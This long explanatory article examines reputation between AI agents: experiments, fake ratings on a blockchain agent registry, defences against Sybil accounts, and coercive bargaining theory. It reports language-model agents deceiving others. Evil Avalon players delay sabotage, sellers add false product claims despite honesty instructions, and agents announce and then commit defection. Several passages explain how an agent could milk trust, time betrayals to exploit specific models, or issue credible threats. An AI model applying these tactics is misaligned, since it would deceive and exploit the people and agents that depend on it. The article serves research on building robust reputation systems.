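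Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 show a different weakness of trust scores. In the first round, about 90 per cent of agents announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one. By the fourth, they all announced the expensive meal, and the trust they reported in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4. Everyone's payoff stayed at 2 points, the result when nobody cooperates. The scores had come to measure whether agents told the truth about defecting, so a buyer or partner would be wrong to read a high score as a sign of good treatment.

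### Waiting for the right moment in Avalon

In the card game *The Resistance: Avalon*, waiting before a betrayal is a familiar human strategy. In a five-player game, two players secretly belong to an evil team. Players vote on who goes on each of up to five missions, and an evil player on a mission can let it succeed or secretly sabotage it. The evil team wins if three missions fail, or if it identifies Merlin, a loyal player who knows which players are evil, at the end of the game. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games, some with more than five players. In most games, the agents remembered earlier games with the same opponents.

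The agents formed reputations and used them. In a series of 50 games, the two players whom the others had described most favourably after game 20 received 46 per cent more places on approved missions in the remaining games than the two described least favourably. The difference was 38 per cent when Ellawela left out places that leaders gave themselves. But the program drew new roles at random for each game, so the agents could not infer a player's current side from its reputation. For this reason, one agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". A trusted player that drew an evil role would have more opportunities for sabotage.

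Within a game, evil players often let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. How often they did this depended on how much the model reasoned before acting.

| Setting (five players) | Games in which evil waited |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning, reasoning experiment | 0 of 6 |
| Medium reasoning | 5 of 6 |
| High reasoning | 4 of 6 |
| Low reasoning, all other experiments | 27 of 76 |

More reasoning seems to help an agent delay a betrayal, but 12 games at the higher reasoning settings are too few to show how strong the effect is. In one of those games, an evil player let the first and third missions succeed before it betrayed the other players.

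Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing deliberate milking by language-model agents, but the rules assigned the agents the role of traitor, and they decided only when to act on it. Ellawela also identified the strategy from the agents' moves, which could have another motive. The first mission has only two members, so if it fails, a loyal member knows that the other is evil. An evil player may therefore choose not to sabotage it just to avoid exposure.

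### How victims respond to a broken trust

How much an agent gains by exploiting trust depends partly on how much less careful a good record makes others, and how quickly they become careful again. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured both by counting how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four puzzles, each solved by one agent. Checking another agent's puzzle cost a coin. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong combination, but if nobody submitted a combination, it eliminated an agent at random.

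Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script that determined which games it answered incorrectly. The others had to infer its errors from conflicting answers or a failed escape. The table shows the average number of checks per game, counting only games the fourth agent answered correctly.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Fourth agent always right | Fourth agent wrong in the first game |
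|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked a reliable team roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than they did without any memory. This drop in checking gives an agent the opportunity to exploit the trust it has built. After a single early error, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 still checked much less than they would have among strangers, so most of that opportunity remained.

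The timing of errors mattered more than their number, at least for the two Claude models. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at the fourth agent when that agent had been wrong in the first two games. The share was only 24 per cent, close to an equal share among four puzzles, when the errors came in games one and five, even though the second error was more recent. Opus showed the same pattern, with 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that wanted to exploit these models would do better to space out its betrayals, much as Pei's seller repairs its reputation between betrayals.

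Models differed on whether an earlier good record helped an agent that later made errors. Chen compared an agent that made two errors at the start with one that made two errors after three reliable games. By the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of the agent that had first been reliable, aiming 39 per cent of its checks at it, compared with 55 per cent for the agent that had started with errors. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the agent that had first been reliable. The figures were 92 per cent compared with 82 for GPT-5.1, and 43 per cent compared with 21 for Gemini. An agent that builds trust in order to exploit it therefore can't count on its record to soften the reaction unless it knows which model it faces.

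The fourth agent made errors on a schedule, without planning a betrayal or drifting into one, and gained nothing from them. The other agents may have treated the errors as incompetence, and they might respond more harshly to a partner that had clearly profited from deceiving them. Chen also ran only five or ten series per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

Constant checking did not work well in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates almost as often after a long run of correct answers as it did without any memory, and it earned the lowest score in every condition. In the series with errors, 99 per cent of its agents' eliminations occurred when nobody had submitted a combination. Trusting a wrong answer was almost never the cause.

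## How are reputation scores faked, and what stops it?

The seller in a milking scheme earns its good score honestly before abusing it, but other agents have scores they never earned. An agent can rate itself through *Sybil identities*, accounts that look independent but that one party secretly runs. It can also trade good ratings with accomplices, file false complaints against rivals, or escape a bad reputation by re-entering under a new name. Under the beta formula from the first section, 18 fake good reports raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.95. The same number of false complaints lowers the score of a rival with 18 good reports from 0.95 to 0.5.

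Software makes extra identities easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or nearly 90 agents per person. Many of those accounts may be harmless, but a reputation system is easy to deceive if it counts each one as a separate source.

### Coming back under a new name

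The cheating threshold of m/(1 − w) assumed that a cheat never finds another customer. Suppose instead that it returns under a new name, earns nothing for k rounds while others distrust it, and then earns m per round as before. It gives up the honest profit only for the round in which it cheats and the k rounds after that, so cheating pays when

g > m(1 + w + w² + … + wᵏ).

With m = 1, w = 0.9 and a wait of five rounds, the threshold falls from 10 to about 4.7. A seller that would have stayed honest when cheating brought in 5 now cheats, and can cheat again each time it regains trust. If others trust newcomers immediately, the threshold falls to 1, and cheating is worthwhile whenever it brings in more than the ordinary profit. Fake praise from Sybil accounts makes re-entry more attractive by shortening the wait.

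A longer wait raises the threshold, but honest newcomers have to wait too. A five-round wait cuts a new honest seller's expected earnings from 10 to 5.9.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that a community can't avoid losing some cooperation if its members can freely change names. In their model, players are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating gives the partner a benefit of b = 2 at a cost of c = 1 to the cooperator. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

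If players have to keep their names, they can cooperate with newcomers and punish only those who misbehaved in the previous round. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium, as long as no more than half of the players leave after each round. If players can change names freely, this arrangement fails because a player can exploit its partner, take a new name and be treated as a cooperative newcomer.

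In theory, a community could still trust newcomers if everyone threatened to defect forever after a single defection by anyone, but one malicious player or one mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that when a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players.

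In their game, a single round of dues can be enough to deter players from exploiting a partner and then changing names. A player that does this gains 1 point, then loses at least 2 in the next round, when an established player exploits it instead of cooperating. The community's loss depends on turnover. An established player and a newcomer earn 1 point between them instead of 2, so if a tenth of the players are new in each round, these encounters alone reduce the total by about 9 per cent compared with full cooperation. Newcomers lose more than the community does, because the players who exploit them gain. An agent created for a single task would always be a newcomer.

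### Charging for names, or issuing only one

An entry fee can replace the dues. If newcomers are trusted at once but must pay a fee F, a cheat that returns in the next round gains when g > m + wF. In the running example, the fee must be about 4.4 to deter a seller that could gain 5 by cheating. That would keep out an honest seller that expects to earn only 4 in total, and Friedman and Resnick point out that fees exclude participants with little to gain. A fee also doesn't stop anyone with more to gain from cheating, or a rival willing to pay it for an account from which to post slander.

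Friedman and Resnick's other proposal is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A certificate provider gives each person only one name for a particular marketplace or forum, without revealing who they are, so they can't escape a bad reputation there by changing names. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, because an owner who got one name per agent could create more agents. Such identifiers would stop re-entry under a new name and most self-rating, but separate owners could still praise each other or slander a competitor.

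### Fake feedback in a public registry

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and posting feedback on them, shows what can happen when names cost almost nothing. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback posted on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

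ERC-8004 lets anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator rate the agent, even without having dealt with it. An owner can get around this rule by putting a little money into a new account and posting from there. The only cost is the blockchain's transaction fee, typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. One more top rating was enough to lift a typical agent's average score above 90 out of 100.

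The standard also doesn't enforce a common rating scale, so a single extreme value can outweigh any number of honest ratings. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against unfiltered averages and expect other services to filter the feedback, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to assess the reviewers did not yet exist.

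To detect Sybil reviewers, they found the account that first sent money to each reviewer's account. They followed these links back to an original funder and flagged reviewers who shared one, even reviewers on different blockchains. They ignored money that came from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. They then recalculated each agent's average without the flagged feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
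|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score, where feedback remained | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents had no feedback except the flagged ratings. Among agents that had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered scores on Ethereum and raised them on BNB Smart Chain. One funder was behind 20 accounts that posted about three quarters of all feedback on BNB Smart Chain, mostly with a score of exactly 70. A script that gives nearly every agent 70 lowers the score of any agent whose other ratings are higher, so the flagged reviewers on that chain were not necessarily slandering anyone.

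On Ethereum, the flagged feedback was more common among agents that customers were likely to choose. Of the rated agents that had a valid registration and advertised a service, 81 per cent had received it, compared with 9 per cent of those whose registration linked to no details. Removing it lowered the first group's median score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers deliberately chose the agents most worth promoting.

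On Base, flagged feedback reached at least 94 per cent of rated agents in every category, including thousands that gave no details a customer could use. This looks more like scripts working through a list of agents than selective targeting. In one case, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more. Fees may explain part of the difference from Ethereum, where a rating cost about 20 times as much and attackers had more reason to be selective.

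The method can also flag innocent reviewers, because an exchange or a platform may be the first to send money to many unrelated customers. On Base, it flagged 93 per cent of the 770 ratings that cited a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such citations mean little because nobody verifies them. But they traced 669 citations on Base to real payments. These reviewers may have paid themselves or cited someone else's payment, though some could have been genuine customers.

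People running simple scripts could have produced all the fake ratings, so none of this shows that AI agents learned to cheat. Xiong and colleagues also did not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

### Making fake praise expensive

Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, which one extreme rating can't move far. This would help against a lone attacker, but not when most ratings are fake, as they seem to be on two of the three blockchains. A reputation system then needs a way to determine which raters deserve more weight.

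The amount a rater has spent is an obvious measure. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) tested it in a simulated market of 1,000 rule-based agents. A fifth of them were scammers who bought from each other and praised each other in rings of about eight. The scammers made ten times as many purchases as honest agents, but smaller ones.

Weighting ratings by money reduced the scammers' income from 22 per cent of their spending to between 8 and 18 per cent, depending on the settings, when a typical fake purchase was a hundredth of the size of an honest one. When a typical fake purchase was a tenth of the size, the weighting raised their income from 2 per cent to as much as 37 per cent under some settings, and hardly lowered it under any. At that size, a scammer's many fake purchases added up to as much money as an honest agent's real ones,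 so the weighting no longer put the scammer at a disadvantage. High scores then probably led buyers to scammers they would rarely have found by chance.

Weighting raters by their competence has a similar limit. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated five to ten colluding agents that called each other repeatedly to appear popular. A ranking by usage alone favoured them most, while one that also considered competence, speed, cost and risk made them much less prominent. But the simulated colluders were slightly slower and riskier than average, so competent colluders would be harder to demote. The method also relies on measures of competence that colluders can't fake.

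*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) counts money only if it reaches a service that the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid $10 to a translation service, and an attacker wants the buyer to hire the attacker's service next. The attacker can create a hundred accounts that each pay its service $1,000, but the attacker keeps that money, so Anduin gives these payments no weight by themselves. To influence the buyer's ratings, the accounts must also pay the translation service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If they pay it $2 in total, the attacker's service gets a rating of at most 2, however many accounts share the payment. In the strictest version of Anduin, the rating can never exceed 10, the number of dollars the buyer has spent.

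Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made through x402, a protocol for automatic online payments. The most accurate version relaxes the strict limit. For 23.6 per cent of buyers, its top-ranked service was the next new one they paid, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating Anduin's ranking cost 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9 per cent for a ranking that simply counted customers who also used one of the buyer's existing services.

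These figures measure how well Anduin predicts what buyers will pay for, not how well those services treat them. Its protection also works only if the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. An attacker that runs one honest and popular service can route payments through it and get the money back. Anduin doesn't stop milking either, because past payments keep supporting a service's rating for some time after it starts cheating. Slander is harder, since payments contain no complaints. Honest newcomers are again at a disadvantage, because a service with no customers in common with the buyer gets no rating.

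*AgentValve* (2026) applies the same principle to payments. It limits how much trust each agent can extend to another, so creating more fake identities doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents place in them.

### Punishing liars without knowing the truth

Even an honest rater may not know whether a seller lied, for example about whether a product is organic. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that platforms can use when they can't check such claims and see only complaints. When the researchers put language-model sellers under pressure to outdo competitors, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims the sellers added to their listings were false, even though the sellers had been instructed to be honest.

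The design, called CARP, forgives a certain rate of complaints, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If a seller's complaint rate D exceeds the tolerated rate τ, its reputation r, which ranges from 0 to 1, falls by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully and therefore report fewer of its lies. In the main experiments, τ was 7.5 per cent and λ was 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation was 4.6 times the penalty for one with a reputation of zero.

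This calculation depends on three assumptions. Misled buyers must complain more often than satisfied ones. Sellers who are mostly honest must be the largest group, so that the platform can estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers who receive the fewest complaints. The platform must also know roughly how much less buyers scrutinise trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assumed this amount rather than measuring it.

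The test markets had 30 sellers each and were built from real product catalogues. The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. CARP was compared with five other penalties, including one based on the beta formula, and it protected buyers and honest sellers best overall with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96 per cent under the beta formula and 89 per cent under a version of CARP that forgave no complaints.

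However, the penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less only when the program also added a note to their prompt, after their reputation had fallen, saying that a change to their listing was hurting their sales and that they should reverse it. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A neutral note added at the same moments had almost no effect.

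Yang and colleagues interpret the improvement as self-interested honesty. But the effective note also contained an instruction to reverse a change, and no group of sellers received the note without the penalty, so some of the effect may be obedience. A platform also can't usually add notes to the prompts of agents that belong to others. CARP would have to protect buyers from such sellers mainly by moving sales away from liars. The comparison of penalties doesn't show how well that would work, because all the sellers in it received the note.

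In a further test, sellers were told the tolerated complaint rate and instructed to lie just enough to stay below it. They lied more than that, and 24 to 35 per cent of buyers were still misled under CARP. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller that stayed only just below the limit would avoid the penalty and mislead about 2 per cent of buyers. That figure rises to 12.5 per cent if a fifth of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the protection breaks down when lies produce hardly any more complaints than honest listings.

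All of these complaints came from real buyers who were either misled or mistaken. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work, and fake buyers could help a bad seller escape the penalty or trigger it for an honest one. A seller with 15 complaints from 100 sales can buy 100 of its own products through Sybil accounts and never complain, which lowers its rate to the tolerated 7.5 per cent and removes the penalty. An honest seller with 5 mistaken complaints from 100 sales exceeds the limit after three false ones from a rival, and the better its reputation, the larger the penalty for each further complaint. CARP therefore needs a separate safeguard that makes fake purchases expensive, and it also needs a limit on re-entry.

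## Why can a reputation help a coercive bargainer?

Some bargainers want a reputation for following through on threats and commitments, rather than the reputation for treating others well discussed so far. In *coercive bargaining*, an agent seeks a larger share by making a threat or by binding itself to refuse anything less. This works only if the other side believes the agent will follow through, and a long record of doing so is good evidence that it will.

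### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI agents may hurry to bind themselves to aggressive demands before others do. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash.

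Kokotajlo calls agents that choose their actions purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats came about. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, even though they would all do better if everyone thought for longer first.

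Two agents may also make commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely, but use different formulas for a fair split to define bullying. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and did not present such disasters as the default outcome.

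One objection is that coercion would hurt an agent with many future counterparts, because others would hear that it is a bully and avoid it or join forces against it. This assumes that a reputation for bullying does the bully more harm than good. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation decides most ordinary cases, but he means the victim's reputation. A child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, so even a child who thinks only of consequences may refuse.

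*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes the standard result that agents have a reason to keep their commitments if later partners can see their history. This applies to threats as well as promises, so a public record could make coercion more effective.

### Dividing ten points

The prisoner's dilemma seems to support the reply. A record of defection hurts an agent in that game because the best response to a known defector is to defect or, where possible, to refuse to deal with it.

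Suppose two agents have to divide 10 points and get nothing if they disagree. One is known never to take less than 8, so the other does best to accept 2 points rather than get none. If the first agent would otherwise have agreed to an equal split, its reputation earns it 3 extra points in every such deal, so it benefits when more agents know its record.

The result changes if the other agent can get 4 points elsewhere, because it then rejects the 2 points and leaves the first agent with nothing. If the first agent meets both kinds of partner and can't tell them apart, it earns 8 points only from those without an alternative. Once more than three eighths of its partners have an alternative, it would earn more by always offering an equal split, which both kinds accept.

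A partner without an alternative can still make the demand unprofitable by accepting it only some of the time. If it accepts slightly fewer than five in eight demands for 8 points, the demander averages less than the 5 points it would get from an equal split. The partner loses some of its 2-point payoffs this way, and the policy deters only a demander that knows about it before committing. If the demander has already committed, each refusal leaves both agents with nothing and doesn't change the demand.

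### Threats against a target that cannot leave

An agent can't escape some threats by refusing to deal with the threatener. Suppose one agent can destroy 8 points of another's property and demands 3 points not to. If the target refuses to deal with the threatener, it will still lose the property. The table compares this case with the earlier ones, using the usual b = 3 and c = 1 for the prisoner's dilemma.

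| Situation | Target's payoff from giving in | Target's payoff from refusing | Effect of the record on the coercer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a known defector | −1 | 0 | Harmful |
| Split of 10, no alternative | 2 | 0 | Helpful |
| Split of 10, 4 points available elsewhere | 2 | 4 | Harmful |
| Threat to destroy 8 points unless the target pays 3 | −3 | −8 | Helpful |

In each row, the coercer benefits from a reputation for carrying on whatever the target does, provided the target is better off giving in. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving in means cooperating with the defector.

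Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener as well as the target. If the threatener meets a target only once, it gains nothing by punishing a refusal, and a target that realises this won't take the threat seriously. A visible record gives the threatener a reason to punish, because backing down can lead later targets to refuse too. Suppose that later targets hand over 3 points each as long as the threatener has always carried out its threats, and that another target follows with probability w = 0.8. Backing down once would then lose the threatener an expected 0.8 × 3/(1 − 0.8) = 12 points, so it is willing to give up as many as 12 points to punish a target that refused to hand over 3. A higher w or a more widely known record strengthens this motive, just as it strengthens the motive to help in the cooperation condition of the first section.

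The target can build a reputation too. If it expects further threats with the same probability of 0.8, it loses an average of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 points by paying every time, including the current payment. If a single refusal would deter all later threats, it does better to refuse and lose 8 points now. But if the threatener could destroy 50 points, the target would do better to pay. Kokotajlo worries about this case. He argues that threats between AIs could be devastating enough to outweigh the value of a reputation for standing firm. He adds that an AI may have little use for such a reputation, because it may not believe it lives among other powerful agents that would bully it if it showed weakness.

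If both sides protect their reputations, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Both then suffer a loss that neither would have chosen in a single encounter.

Economists have studied this kind of reputation in the chain-store game, in which a company with shops in many towns faces a possible competitor in each. Fighting a competitor loses money locally, but a record of fighting may deter competitors elsewhere. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the classic models assume the company stays in every market even when it fails to keep a competitor out. In reality, a successful competitor might displace it. If a coercer's targets can remove it, it may likewise not last long enough to profit from its reputation.

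Threats are also often harder to prove than promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that proving a commitment often requires the other side's help, for instance to inspect a program, and that the target of a threat doesn't want to help. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill a hostage. A public record of threats carried out partly solves this problem, because the threatener can build it without the target's help.

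The same essay warns against relying on reputation when stakes rise over time, because an agent can build trust while stakes are low and exploit it once they are high (reputation milking). An agent that might eventually eliminate the others also has less reason to protect its reputation, since it would have fewer future dealings with them.

### Bargaining with someone who may be obstinate

In the split of 10, everyone knew that the demander would never yield, but in practice others can usually only suspect this. Abreu and Gul published the standard model of such bargaining in 2000. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, use a simple version in which two players each demand the same share of a surplus, and that share is more than half. Either player may concede at any moment, giving the other the share it demanded and keeping the rest. Each player has a known probability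 of being *obstinate*, in which case it will never concede. Otherwise it is flexible, but it can pretend to be obstinate by waiting.

Suppose that both players demand 0.6, that the discount rate is 0.1 (waiting costs about 10 per cent of a payoff per unit of time), and that each player is obstinate with probability 0.1. A player that concedes gets 0.4, so delaying the concession costs about 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per unit of time. If the other player concedes first, the waiting player gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good when the other player concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per unit of time. With r for the discount rate and α for the share demanded, the general formula is

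concession rate = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

In equilibrium, both players concede at this rate, at times the other can't predict. If one conceded faster, the other would prefer to wait, and if it conceded more slowly, the other would prefer to give in.

Only flexible players ever concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. The probability grows as 0.1 × e^(0.2t), where t is the time elapsed. It reaches 27 per cent after 5 units of time, 74 per cent after 10 and 100 per cent after about 11.5. By then every flexible player has conceded, so if neither player has given in, both are obstinate and they will never agree. This happens in one negotiation in a hundred. Half of all negotiations end within 1.7 units of time, but waiting still reduces a flexible player's expected payoff to 0.4, compared with 0.5 from an immediate equal split.

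A player gains when others think it more likely to be obstinate than its opponent. Any doubt about whether each player is obstinate must disappear at the same moment for both, because a flexible player has no reason to keep waiting once it is sure the other will never concede. The player with the weaker reputation therefore concedes at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't concede, its reputation rises to match the other player's. If the stronger player is obstinate with probability z₁ and the weaker one with probability z₂, the chance of this immediate concession is 1 − z₂/z₁. The table applies this to a flexible player whose opponent is obstinate with probability 0.1.

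| Player's probability of obstinacy | Chance that the opponent concedes at once | Player's expected share | Opponent's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The first increase in reputation helps the player most. The player's extra share comes from shorter delays, so the opponent is no worse off than before, but it still gets less than it would from an equal split.

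### Why the greediest demand may fail

The formula also limits how much a player should demand. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) explains that players in Abreu and Gul's model face a trade-off between demanding more and building a reputation faster.

In the earlier case, both players are obstinate with probability 0.1. If one of them demands 0.5 instead of 0.6, its opponent now gets 0.5 by conceding. The opponent therefore loses more by waiting, and will keep waiting only if a concession is more likely. So the modest player, if flexible, has to concede at a faster rate. Each moment it doesn't concede is then stronger evidence that it is obstinate, and its reputation grows faster than its opponent's. To catch up, the opponent concedes at once 37 per cent of the time. This raises the modest player's expected share from 0.40 to 0.44, even though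 it demanded less. If only one player in a thousand were obstinate, its share would be about 0.48. A player that instead demanded 0.8 would have the slower-growing reputation and would still expect only 0.40.

In Abreu and Gul's full model, where players choose their demands, this pressure leads to almost immediate agreement when obstinate players are very rare. Pei and Vairo show that delays can return if a seller's production cost is uncertain. A seller whose cost is above the price on offer would lose money by accepting, so its refusal is credible even without a reputation. A low-cost seller has an incentive to pretend that its cost is high, and some delay is needed to discourage this.

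People seem to bargain more stubbornly than the basic theory predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite eBay data in which only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement. They also cite a laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's model, in which people made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the model predicts.

The model also implies that an agent in a commitment race gains nothing by binding itself in secret. In the symmetric example, a truly obstinate player earns an average of 0.39, slightly less than a flexible player that pretends to be obstinate, because it sometimes meets another obstinate player. If half of all players were obstinate, an obstinate player's average would fall to 0.26 and a quarter of all negotiations would never end. An agent profits by proving its commitment, because a flexible opponent that is certain it faces an obstinate player gives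 in at once.

*The Commitment Races problem* expects proving a commitment to be easier for AIs, which could bind themselves by changing their own code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more doubtful, since AIs trained by current methods may be as hard for each other to interpret as human brains are. If proof remains difficult, agents will have to rely more on their track records, and moderate demands may get better results than extreme ones.

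### One reputation in several negotiations

An agent with many counterparts often negotiates with several at once, and each can watch how it treats the others. According to the reply to the commitment-race worry, this is where reputation should matter most. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player that bargains with two others at once. All players demand the same share, and everyone sees every concession. The central player is either obstinate in both negotiations or flexible in both, so if it concedes to one opponent, the other learns that it is flexible, and in equilibrium it then concedes to both.

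If the central player is at least as likely to be obstinate as each of its opponents, the outcome is the same as in two separate negotiations, and toughness helps as before. If one opponent has the strongest reputation for obstinacy of the three, it can wait at first while the other two bargain. The central player is now more reluctant to concede, because conceding would settle both disputes on bad terms. But waiting also delays its payoff from both disputes. To keep it from conceding immediately, the weaker opponent has to concede at a faster rate than in a separate negotiation.

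This faster rate helps the weaker opponent for the same reason that a modest demand helped the player above. Its reputation improves more with each moment it doesn't concede, so it has less need to concede immediately. The central player may even have to concede immediately instead.

For example, suppose the central player is obstinate with probability 0.25, its stronger opponent with probability 0.45 and its weaker opponent with probability 0.20. Both disputes are worth 1, and the demands and discount rate are the same as before. The equilibrium gives flexible players the following expected payoffs.

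| Player | Two separate negotiations | Linked negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Central player, total from both | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Stronger opponent | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Weaker opponent | 0.40 | 0.43 |

In the separate negotiations, the weaker opponent concedes immediately 20 per cent of the time. In the linked negotiations, the weaker opponent never concedes immediately, and the central player does so 17 per cent of the time.

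Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that linking the negotiations never makes the central player better off. The player's loss is larger when more is at stake in the dispute with the stronger opponent, and it persists as obstinate players become very rare. They suggest this may be why small creditors can get favourable terms from a government that is also negotiating with larger ones. In simulations with three opponents, a reputation for toughness could still be a disadvantage for the central player.

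These results only partly support the reply. A reputation that carries over from one partner to another can reduce a tough bargainer's advantage, but this happens because the bargainer can't make concessions selectively, not because others avoid it for being a bully. A central player with the strongest reputation loses nothing. The model leaves out alternative partners, so it can't show how much the central player would lose if its opponents could leave.

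One proposed remedy is to remove the memory that such reputations depend on. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider AI agents that run on secure hardware and can prove they have deleted certain information. An agent that has provably forgotten past offers can't use them to sustain a threat based on reputation, so the parties may agree sooner. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. Deleting the whole record would also protect agents that cheat, so a market might do better to hide how hard an agent bargained but show whether it delivered what it promised.

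### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Coercion is possible in the prisoner's dilemma too, if the same two players meet again and again. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that guarantee a player a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. If P is the payoff from mutual defection, an *extortion strategy* enforces

extortioner's average payoff − P = χ × (opponent's average payoff − P),

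where χ (the Greek letter chi) is a number greater than 1 that the extortioner chooses. Of everything the two players earn above mutual defection, the extortioner's share is χ/(1 + χ), or three quarters when χ = 3.

With b = 3 and c = 1, P is 0 and one such strategy is very simple. The extortioner defects if its opponent defected in the previous round. If its opponent cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of 60 per cent. Suppose the opponent cooperates in a share y of rounds. In the long run the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y, which gives the two players these average payoffs:

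- extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y
- opponent: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

The extortioner earns three times as much as its opponent for any value of y above zero. The opponent can reduce both payoffs by defecting more often, but it can't change the ratio. If it cares only about its own payoff, it does best to cooperate every time and earn 0.8, compared with the 2 points it would earn from steady mutual cooperation. As in the split of 10, the weaker side accepts a poor deal because refusing would leave it with nothing.

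An opponent that learns by trial and error can be led into this position without knowing what the extortioner is doing, because it earns more whenever it cooperates more. The extortioner must keep its own strategy fixed while the opponent learns. An opponent that recognises the strategy could hold out for better terms, and each side would then again be waiting for the other to give in.

Extortion does badly in large populations where successful strategies spread. When two extortioners meet, each would have to earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn zero. After a few rounds, both defect permanently. A rare extortioner among agents that always cooperate earns 2.4 points per round, more than the 2 points the cooperators earn with each other. But as extortioners multiply, they meet each other more often. Once they make up more than a third of the population,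 the cooperators earn more, because they get 0.8 points per round against an extortioner.

Tit for tat is a harder opponent because it copies the extortioner's occasional defections. Cooperation between them also breaks down and both end up with zero, while tit-for-tat players earn 2 with each other as long as nobody defects by mistake. An extortioner therefore falls far behind in a large population that mostly plays tit for tat. It still never earns less than its current opponent in the long run, which is enough when there are only two players, but in a large population its success depends on how its total compares with everyone else's.

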